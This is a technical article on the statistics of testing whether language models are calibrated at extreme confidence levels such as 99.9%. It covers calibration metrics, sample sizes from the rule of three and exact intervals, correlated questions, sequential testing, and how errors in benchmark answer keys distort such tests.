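# Measuring language model calibration at extreme confidence levels

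## What it means to be calibrated at 99.9%, and why ordinary tests miss it

A language model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Suppose a model answers 100,000 questions a day and says it is "99.9% sure" of every answer, but is right only 99% of the time. If it were calibrated, it would make about 100 errors a day, but it makes about 1,000. Someone who asks it ten questions a day will get a wrong answer about every ten days instead of every hundred, and will probably never notice the problem. An organisation that planned its checking around the stated confidence will have prepared for only a tenth of the errors it gets.

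### Basic terms

The definition most common in machine learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the right answer and P̂ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration at 99.9% is a property of a collection of answers. A single wrong answer at that confidence doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model would get about one in a thousand such answers wrong.

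Stated confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is right or that an event will happen, however it is obtained. The model may write the number as text when asked (verbalized confidence), or a researcher may read the probability that the model's output layer assigns to a piece of text such as "yes" or "B" (token probability). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that either can be well calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated. Extreme confidence means a stated probability above 99% or below 1%, and predictions in these ranges make up the tail. Both ends pose the same problem, since giving an event a 0.1% chance is the same as being 99.9% sure it won't happen.

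A model is overconfident if it is wrong more often than its stated probabilities imply. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their confidence across six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, so by the usual measure, confidence minus accuracy, they were overconfident by nine percentage points. The model in the opening example is overconfident by only 0.9 points, but it does worse on the ratio of actual errors to the errors its confidence implies. Its ratio is ten, while the 11 models made 21 errors per hundred answers where their confidence implied 12, a ratio of 1.75. The choice of measure matters little near the middle of the scale, but in the tail the two measures lead to opposite conclusions.

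Log odds are a suitable scale for extreme confidence levels. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%. When the chance of error, 1−p, is small, each tenfold drop in that chance raises the log odds by about 2.3.

| Stated confidence | Errors implied per 100,000 answers | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 91% | 9,000 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 4.6 |
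| 99.9% | 100 | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 9.2 |

### Diagrams and scores

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability, usually after sorting the predictions into bins. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones fall below it. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2's most frequent stated confidence was 95 and that it was right on 85% of those answers, which puts their point ten percentage points below the diagonal.

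Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions in each bin. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy case of nine predictions and five bins:

- The top bin holds three predictions with an average confidence of 86.7%. Two are right, so the gap is 20 points.
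- The next bin holds four predictions averaging 68.75%. Three are right, for a gap of 6.25 points.
- The middle bin holds two predictions averaging 54.5%. One is right, for a gap of 4.5 points.
- The other two bins are empty.

Weighting the gaps by 3/9, 4/9 and 2/9 gives an ECE of about 0.104.

Scoring rules instead grade each prediction separately. Some rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and whose payment equals the probability she gave to whatever happens. Her expected payment is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 if she reports her true beliefs, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true beliefs.

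The two best-known proper scoring rules are the Brier score and the log score. In the form used here, lower is better for both. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The log score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same answer scores 0.105 if right and 2.30 if wrong. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, whereas the log score has no upper limit, and much of the choice between them at extreme confidence depends on this difference.

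### Calibrated but useless

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence says almost nothing about which answers are right. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that ECE alone can mislead in this way.

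*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes three confidence estimators for a model that gets half its answers right. The first is all-knowing. It assigns 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one, and its ECE is zero. The second assigns 50% to every answer, and its ECE is also zero. The third assigns 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one, so it separates them perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.25.

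The constant guess lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect sorting. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, just as ECE does not measure discrimination.

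*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) shows how far the two can differ in practice. It studies a gate, a system that acts on answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The paper uses 10,705 answers from Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, and 81% of them were right. It compares eight ways of assigning a confidence to each answer. In one, called self-score, the model wrote a probability alongside its answer. In another, called LLM judge, the same model graded the answer in a separate call. A third used Laya, a model built to output a probability for yes-or-no decisions. Alves and Vermeersch also trained a "head", a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether the answer is right.

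| Method | ECE | Resolution | AUROC | Share of answers automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Self-score | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The head is the only one of the five that could run most of the workload at 95% accuracy, though anyone choosing on ECE alone would reject it and pick one of the bottom three. The reason is resolution, which is how far the accuracy of the different bins spreads around the overall accuracy. Up to small corrections for binning, the Brier score equals reliability error (the squared gap between confidence and accuracy) minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the base rate, the share of answers that are right overall. The self-score and the judge got their low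 ECE largely by clustering near the base rate. Across all 10,705 answers, the self-score took only 8 distinct values and the judge 13.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log odds of the scores. It cut the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing how the head ranked the answers. The self-score's ECE also fell below 0.01, but this kind of rescaling can't rank right answers above wrong ones where the original scores didn't. Their evidence comes from one small model, and about 98% of the questions came from a single reading-comprehension set, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to stronger models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern. Three kinds of confidence signal had ECEs between 0.036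 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but one had more than double the resolution of verbalized confidence. The three signals covered somewhat different questions, which slightly weakens the comparison.

Laya's results are the most relevant to extreme confidence. Its scores spread over a continuous range and tracked the diagonal well, so its calibration was not an artefact of clustering. It could automate 57.3% of the answers at a target of 90% accuracy, but almost none at 95%. Although it was well calibrated on average, it had no group of top-scoring answers that were reliably right. A model that is right 81% of the time overall can be calibrated at 99.9% only if it can identify a group of answers in which one in a thousand is wrong. The exception is a set of questions so easy that the model gets 99.9% of them right, where it could simply give every answer 99.9% confidence. The highest accuracy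 target in the study was 97%.

### What ten bins hide

Many evaluations don't measure calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

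Researchers who measure calibration commonly use ten bins of equal width, so the top bin runs from 90% to 100%. That bin groups a stated confidence of 91%, which implies 9,000 errors per 100,000 answers, with one of 99.99%, which implies ten. In log odds, the part of the bin from 90% to 99.99% spans about 7 units, while the eight bins from 10% to 90% span 4.4 units in total.

That top bin can hide an error rate ten times higher than the model's confidence implies. Suppose the bin holds 10,000 answers. The model gave 9,000 of them 95% confidence and is right on exactly 95% of those. It gave the other 1,000 a confidence of 99.9% but is right on only 99%, so it made ten errors there instead of one. Average confidence in the bin is 95.49% and accuracy is 95.40%, a difference too small to see on a printed diagram. If the model had got nine more of the first 9,000 right, the gap would be exactly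 zero, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives this cancellation as the reason ECE is too low when there are too few bins.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, found that averaging within a bin hid miscalibration in an image classifier. In its top bin, confidence and accuracy differed by only 2.15 percentage points. Yet the classifier was right on just half of the images with confidence between 90% and 91%, and on fewer than 73% of those between 90% and 96%. Most images had confidence above 98%, where the gap was small, so they dominated the average. The miscalibration in this case was at the bottom of the bin, but the same averaging would hide miscalibration at the top whenever the extreme predictions were the minority.

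Language models' confidence values also cluster near the top of the scale. In Dai and Wang's tests, the three most frequent confidence values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. An error that large is visible in any calibration diagram. Special methods are needed to find the smaller errors that remain when a model's extreme confidence values are roughly right, either from the start or after correction.

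Adding more equal-width bins has limited value, because separating 99.9% from everything below it takes a thousand bins, most of them empty or holding a handful of answers. Michael and colleagues added an eleventh bin for a stated confidence of exactly 1. This isolates claims of complete certainty, which imply no errors, but 91% and 99.9% still share a bin. Reliability diagrams also don't normally show how many predictions each bin contains, as Guo and colleagues note, so a reader can't tell whether a point in the top corner is based on ten thousand answers or twenty.

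### Three obstacles

Better bins would still leave three difficulties. The first is that errors are scarce. The largest question set in the study by Michael and colleagues had 2,503 usable questions. A calibrated model that answered all of them at 99.9% confidence would make two or three errors, and chance could easily double that number or reduce it to zero. Errors are also scarce at confidence levels well below 99.9%. In the gated automation study, one method's threshold for 97% accuracy let through only about 300 answers, so it depended on about nine errors. When Alves and Vermeersch chose that method's threshold on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, accuracy was only 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

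Errors in a test's answer key can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that is right 99.9% of the time will appear to make about eleven errors per thousand instead of one, and will look just like the overconfident model in the opening example. The same faulty key would hardly affect a test of calibration at 80% confidence.

Finally, the usual scores barely change when a model is overconfident at this level. The opening model has an ECE of 0.009, while the lowest among the six models that Dai and Wang tested was 0.08, so it would look very well calibrated by that measure. Its Brier score is 0.00998, and would have been 0.00990 if it had stated its true accuracy of 99% every time. In a test of 10,000 questions, one more wrong answer raises the Brier score by about 0.0001, which is more than the penalty for understating the error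 rate tenfold.

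## Working out how many questions are needed

Suppose a model answers 300 questions with 99.9% confidence and gets every one right. A calibrated model would do this about three times in four, but a model with an error rate of 0.5%, five times what its confidence implies, would also do it about one time in five. A perfect score on 300 questions is therefore weak evidence that the 99.9% confidence is justified. The number of questions needed depends on whether the tester wants to detect overconfidence or show that the model's confidence is justified.

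### The rule of three

If a model's true error rate is q and the questions are independent, the chance that it gets n questions in a row right is (1 − q)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the smaller this chance. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = −2.996. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If a model makes no errors on n independent questions, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. For the 300 questions above, the bound is about 1%.

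Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Engineers use the same reasoning to certify equipment, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) extends it to software that sorts cases into two classes.

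The formula can also be solved for the number of error-free answers needed to support a given claim. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates most of the error-free column below for tests that look for harmful outputs, and the arithmetic is the same for wrong answers. The last two columns use the exact method described in the next subsection.

| Accuracy to be shown | Answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
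|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |
| 99.9999% (one error in a million) | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

A single error raises the bound from 3.0/n to 4.7/n. In a test of 3,000 questions, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the tester needs roughly 1,750 more right answers to bring it back to 0.10%. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on what an evaluation could feasibly run. Under that limit, the last two rows can't be tested directly.

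These figures include only answers given at the confidence level being tested, so the number of questions needed may be much larger. If a model is 99.9% confident in only one answer out of five, collecting 2,995 such answers takes about 15,000 questions.

### Exact intervals

The rule of three is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, which works for any number of errors. Suppose a model makes k errors on n questions. The upper end of the interval is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would be just improbable enough to rule out, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would be. For a two-sided 95% interval, each end allows a probability of 2.5%:

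P(k or fewer errors | upper end) = 0.025

P(k or more errors | lower end) = 0.025

The method calculates these probabilities directly from the binomial distribution, hence the name. Software usually reports the two-sided interval, whose upper end is 3.7/n after a run with no errors. The 3.0/n figure comes from a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Either is legitimate, but a test report should state which one it uses.

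Many evaluations instead use a normal approximation, which gives the interval q̂ ± 1.96 × √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n), where q̂ is the observed error rate. This works well enough when a model gets 70% of several thousand questions right, but it breaks down when q̂ is near 0 or 1. The most obvious failure, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out, is that if the model gets everything right, q̂ is zero and the interval contains only zero, even if the model answered just three questions.

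McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated how often the approximate 95% interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the sample is about 600, the interval contains it only 45% of the time. This is because a sample of that size has a 55% chance of containing no events, in which case the interval shrinks to just zero and misses the true rate. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the interval contains the true rate only 6% of the time. Textbooks offer rules of thumb for when the approximation is safe, but Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, concluded that nobody should trust them.

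Researchers disagree somewhat about what to use instead. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a more reliable approximation, or a Bayesian one, because exact intervals are wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke found that planning around the exact interval takes about 40% more data for the same precision. But that advice concerns two-sided intervals across the whole range of accuracies. After a run with no errors, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.7/n, and a model with that error rate would produce such a run nearly 7% of the time instead of 5%.

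Bayesian bounds depend on the prior, the distribution of error rates assumed before the test. If the test produces no errors, a uniform prior gives a bound of almost exactly 3/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, gives 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns of this kind of conflict and recommends building what is known about the event into the prior. That is reasonable for a private decision, but for a published claim of 99.9% reliability, the exact bound seems the better default because it never excludes the true rate more often than its stated confidence level allows.

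### Catching an overconfident model

The model in the opening example is 99.9% sure of its answers but right on only 99% of them. On 300 questions it will make three errors on average, while a calibrated model would make 0.3. The tester has to decide in advance how many errors should count as evidence of overconfidence.

| Raise the alarm at | Chance of catching the overconfident model | Chance of a false alarm for a calibrated model |
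|---|---|---|
| 1 or more errors | 95% | 26% |
| 2 or more errors | 80% | 3.7% |
| 3 or more errors | 58% | 0.4% |

The middle row is 1 minus the chances of no errors and of exactly one error. For the overconfident model, the chance of no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, and the chance of exactly one is 300 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.149, which leaves 0.802. For the calibrated model, these chances are 0.741 and 0.222, which leaves 0.037.

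Kaur weighs test results using likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Making no errors on 300 questions is 15 times as probable if the model is calibrated as it is if the model errs 1% of the time. One error isn't enough to show overconfidence, because it still slightly favours the calibrated model, by 1.5 to 1. Two errors favour overconfidence by nearly 7 to 1, and three by 68 to 1.

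At 99.9% confidence, 300 questions can expose a gap of 0.9 percentage points because a calibrated model makes so few errors that even two suggest overconfidence. Detecting a gap of the same size between 80% and 79.1% would take about 12,000 questions. To catch the overconfident model 95% of the time, a tester can use 628 questions and an alarm at three errors, with a false alarm rate of under 3%.

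Smaller overstatements are much harder to catch. Suppose the model is 99.9% sure but right 99.8% of the time. On 300 questions it makes 0.6 errors on average instead of 0.3, and the two-error alarm goes off only 12% of the time. On 10,000 questions it averages 20 errors instead of 10. Error counts typically differ from their average by about its square root, so a calibrated model will usually make 7 to 13 errors and the overconfident one 15 to 25. An alarm at 16 or more errors catches the overconfident model 84% of the time and goes off falsely just under 5% of the time. Just over 9,000 questions would be enough to catch it 80% of the time. If the model's error rate were one and a half times the rate its confidence implies, instead of twice, that would take about 30,000 questions.

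All these calculations depend on the number of errors that the stated confidence implies, so each extra nine multiplies the number of questions needed by ten. At 99.99%, it takes about 3,000 questions to detect an error rate ten times the implied rate, and about 100,000 to detect one twice the implied rate.

### Confirming is harder than refuting

A model can pass the test even if its claimed error rate is badly wrong. A model whose true error rate is 0.5%, five times the claimed rate, passes the 300-question test 56% of the time. To confirm a claim, the tester has to rule out the error rates that would make it false.

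The strictest test requires an upper bound on the error rate no higher than the claimed rate, which for a model claiming 99.9% confidence means 2,995 answers without an error. A model that is wrong once in a thousand answers has only a 5% chance of passing. To have an even chance, it would have to be wrong only about once in 4,300. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a similar example for a 1% limit, where a process with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A model that passes reliably is underconfident, because it is right more often than it claims.

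A more sensible aim is to confirm the claim to within some factor. With 10,000 answers at 99.9% confidence, a tester who wants to exclude a twofold overstatement can draw these conclusions:

- With 12 errors or fewer, the upper bound is below 0.2%, so the model does not overstate its reliability by a factor of two.
- With 16 errors or more, the error rate is higher than the claimed 0.1%.
- With 13 to 15 errors, neither conclusion is justified, and the only remedy is a larger test.

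On 10,000 questions, a calibrated model with a 0.1% error rate has a 79% chance of making 12 errors or fewer, so 10,000 questions are about enough for both purposes. No finite test can show that the error rate is exactly 0.1%.

Sometimes the tester wants to measure the error rate itself rather than test a particular claim about it. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognition, recommends Doddington's "Rule of 30", which requires at least 30 observed errors to estimate an error rate. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, that means about 30,000 questions. Even then, the exact 95% interval runs from about two thirds of the observed rate to 1.4 times that rate. McGrath and Burke calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 40% of its value takes 24,000 trials by the normal approximation and 34,000 by the exact method. Measuring a rate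 of one in a million to within 40% takes a thousand times as many.

Comparing two models takes more questions than testing one against its own stated confidence, because the stated figure has no sampling error. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes 3,679 prompts per model. About 2,000 questions are enough to detect that a single model claiming a 0.5% error rate is wrong 1% of the time. When events are rare, the data may not favour either forecaster, and Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) explicitly allow for this outcome in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*.

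### Questions that fail together

All the figures so far assume that questions are independent, but they often aren't. If a model has learned the wrong boiling point for a compound, it will probably miss every question that depends on it. Ten rewordings of one question can likewise produce ten errors or none, so they provide little more information than the original.

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that judges the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda. The evaluation set had 17,942 rows, but a generator had built them from nine distinct sentences by varying details such as the greeting and the time expression. If a classifier got all 17,942 right, naively applying the rule of three would put its error rate below 0.02%, but nine independent successes support an upper bound of only 28%. Bayizere's acceptance check counts distinct sentences, and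 it returned no verdict on this set.

Most cases lie between these extremes, and the standard correction for them is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the average number of questions in a family and r is the correlation between the results of two questions in the same family. The questions can be treated as independent when r is 0, while all questions in a family have the same result when r is 1. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 3,000 questions in 300 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 545. If the model makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is then about 0.55%, instead of the 0.10% that 3,000 independent questions would give.

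Correlations of this size do occur. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that allow for related questions with ones that don't. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions were worth just over 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so the 2,500 questions were worth about 700. If the groups of related questions are equal in size, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.3. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

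The design effect is only approximate here. Kaur notes that it corrects a variance and recommends against putting the effective sample size into the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. She prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own error rate drawn from a common distribution. For the 300 families above, this model gives an upper bound of 0.34% after a clean run. Both methods show that the naive bound is far too low, but their own bounds differ by more than half.

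Testers normally estimate r from the results, but at extreme confidence a run may contain no errors, and then it gives no information about whether errors come in clusters. An estimate from harder questions might not apply. The cautious approach is to assume that r is 1 and count families instead of questions. The 3,000 questions then count as 300 and support a claim of 99%. To show 99.9%, it is better to write or find unrelated questions than to add variants of existing ones.

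Repeated runs of the same question don't add questions either. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answers. With n questions and K answers to each, the total is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Sampling more answers per question (increasing K) shrinks only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, repetition can reduce the total variance by at most two thirds. A model with a fixed false belief will give the same wrong answer every time, so repetition doesn't help with errors of that kind.

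Published results do not always make clear which unit they count. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The exact interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, while the normal approximation gives 0.03% to 2.41%. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

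### Pooling confidence levels

Models rarely give the same confidence to thousands of answers. A tester may have some at 99%, some at 99.9% and some at 99.99%, with too few at any one level for a separate test. The tester can combine them into one test. If the model is calibrated, the expected number of errors is the sum of their error probabilities. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general approach, in which each prediction keeps its own probability p and contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total.

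The drawback is that the least confident answers dominate. Consider 10,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Errors implied | Errors if the top group is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 99.99% | 7,000 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Total | 10,000 | 12.7 | 19 |

The model in the last column is wrong ten times as often as its stated confidence implies in the top group and is calibrated elsewhere. To keep its false alarm rate below 5%, a pooled test must flag only models with 20 or more errors, and it then detects this model only about 44% of the time. A separate test of the top group that flags three or more errors detects it 97% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3.4%. Pooling also lets underconfidence at one level offset overconfidence at another. Pooling is most useful for combining levels that imply similar error rates, such as 99.8% and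 99.9%, or when no single level has enough answers to test.

### When to stop and where to draw the line

Extending a test after seeing errors makes it easier to pass. Suppose a tester plans to ask 2,995 questions and accept the claim of 99.9% if there are no errors. After one error, they extend the test to 4,742 questions, where a single error is still acceptable. After a second, they extend it to about 6,294, where two are acceptable. Each of these tests on its own would pass a model with an error rate of exactly 0.1% no more than 5% of the time. A tester who allows both extensions will pass it about 9% of the time, and further extensions raise that figure.

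One remedy is to choose a stopping point that doesn't depend on the number of errors. *Random-Sign IBLTs* (2026) does this when testing a rule for what to do after a data structure fails to decode. The rule is supposed to miss no more often than a set target. Sampling continued until there had been a preset number of decoding failures, regardless of how often the rule missed. Similarly, researchers can question a language model until it has given 3,000 answers at 99.9% confidence, however many are wrong.

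Another remedy is a test that allows continuous checking. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, starting at 1. To distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, the tester multiplies the ratio by 10 after each error and by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, after each right answer. If the tester flags a model as overconfident when the ratio reaches 20, a calibrated model will be flagged at most one time in 20, no matter how often the tester looks or how long the test goes on. Two errors are enough to reach 20 if the second comes by question 179, and three are enough if the third comes by question 435. The test can expose a badly overconfident model quickly, and the tester doesn't have to fix the number of questions in advance.

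The cut-off for extreme confidence also has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. With any set of answers, an analyst can find the most confident mistake, set the cut-off just above it, and report a tail with no errors, perhaps unintentionally. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues make the same complaint about calibration bins, whose arbitrary boundaries let an analyst "fudge results" without meaning to. Developers can have a similar effect by adjusting a system until it passes a particular test, so the final questions should be ones they haven't used.

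Testing several cut-offs is fine if the tester plans for it, but it requires more questions. *Random-Sign IBLTs* made 24 separate judgments and divided the 5% error allowance equally among them, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Each judgment passed if the exact upper bound was at most 1.1 times the target, a criterion also fixed before sampling. The same correction raises the upper bound after a run with no errors from 3.0/n to 6.2/n, so 24 such judgments about 99.9% claims would each need about 6,200 error-free answers instead of 2,995.

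## Choosing questions and checking the answer key

If 1% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, even a model that never makes a mistake will appear to make ten times as many errors as 99.9% confidence implies. A bigger test doesn't help, because the number of correct answers marked wrong grows with it.

### How accurate the key has to be

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability q, and a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. The model loses a mark if it is right where the key is wrong, or if it is wrong and doesn't happen to match a wrong key. Let m be the chance that a wrong answer from the model matches a wrong answer in the key. If key errors are equally common on the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong, then

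apparent error rate = (1 − q)ε + q(1 − mε)

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the same reasoning and assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other options, so m = 1/3 for a four-option question. When q and ε are both small, the apparent error rate is very nearly q + ε. The table assumes m = 0.

| Stated confidence | Errors implied per 100,000 answers | Apparent errors of a calibrated model if 1% of the key is wrong | Ratio | Highest key error rate that inflates the count by no more than a tenth |
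|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 20,800 | 1.04 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,990 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1,099 | 11 | 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 1,010 | 101 | 0.001% |

With 1% of the key wrong, about one apparent error in 26 is false at 80% confidence. At 99.9%, ten out of eleven are.

Manual checking is unlikely to meet the standards in the last column. If 5% of the questions in a set are flawed, reviewers have to catch 99.8% of the flaws to bring the rate down to 0.01%. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through random sampling would then require checking about 30,000 answers without finding a flaw.

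Testers can instead estimate the key's error rate and subtract it, but the estimate has to be very precise. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 99.9% confidence and 110 of them differ from the key. Testers check 1,000 random questions and find ten errors in the key, or 1%. Subtracting that from the 1.1% disagreement rate leaves a model error rate of 0.1%, which matches the model's confidence. However, the exact 95% interval for the key's error rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, so the model's own error rate could be between zero and about 0.6%.

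*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* builds this kind of correction into a version of ECE. It needs only the average rate of label errors within each bin, so nobody has to identify the wrong labels. For extreme confidence, the relevant rate is the one in the tail, which may be lower than the overall rate if the model is less confident on ambiguous questions. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) extends the approach to several annotators who make different kinds of mistake. The corrected labels equal the true ones on average if the annotators' error probabilities are known, but these usually aren't. According to the same paper, recalibrating a model towards agreement with annotators can worsen its calibration against the truth.

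### What re-checking has found

The answer keys of well-known benchmarks fall far short of these standards. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Fourteen experts re-annotated 100 random questions in each of its 57 subjects, and the team estimated that 6.49% of all questions contain errors. Some flawed questions had the wrong answer recorded, some had no correct option or more than one, and some were too unclear to answer. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were flawed. Leaving those out raised the virology score of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B from 57% to 93%.

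Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks, most of which leading models had nearly mastered. They inspected every question that at least one of several models missed. In SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, they found 30 flawed questions out of 300. Cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the apparent errors came from flawed questions, but some were real. The fifteen cleaned sets contain 3,000 questions, just enough to support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, and only if a model gets every one right.

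Harder questions tend to have less accurate answer keys because fewer people can check them. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by specialists. When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the set, second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). The 2024 and 2026 figures cover different versions of the set, but a gap this wide suggests that the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors. A random sample gives a good estimate of a key's error rate only if the reviewers can recognise the errors.

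Another audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covered six physics benchmarks. Physicists checked all 50 questions in one benchmark and 56 of the 70 in another, whatever the model had answered. They found flaws in 30 of the 50 and 21 of the 56. In the other four, they reviewed only the 250 questions that the grader had marked wrong for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The question or its key was at fault in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as (√6/18)P. Grading errors have the same effect on a calibration test as a wrong key, so a tester should count them in ε.

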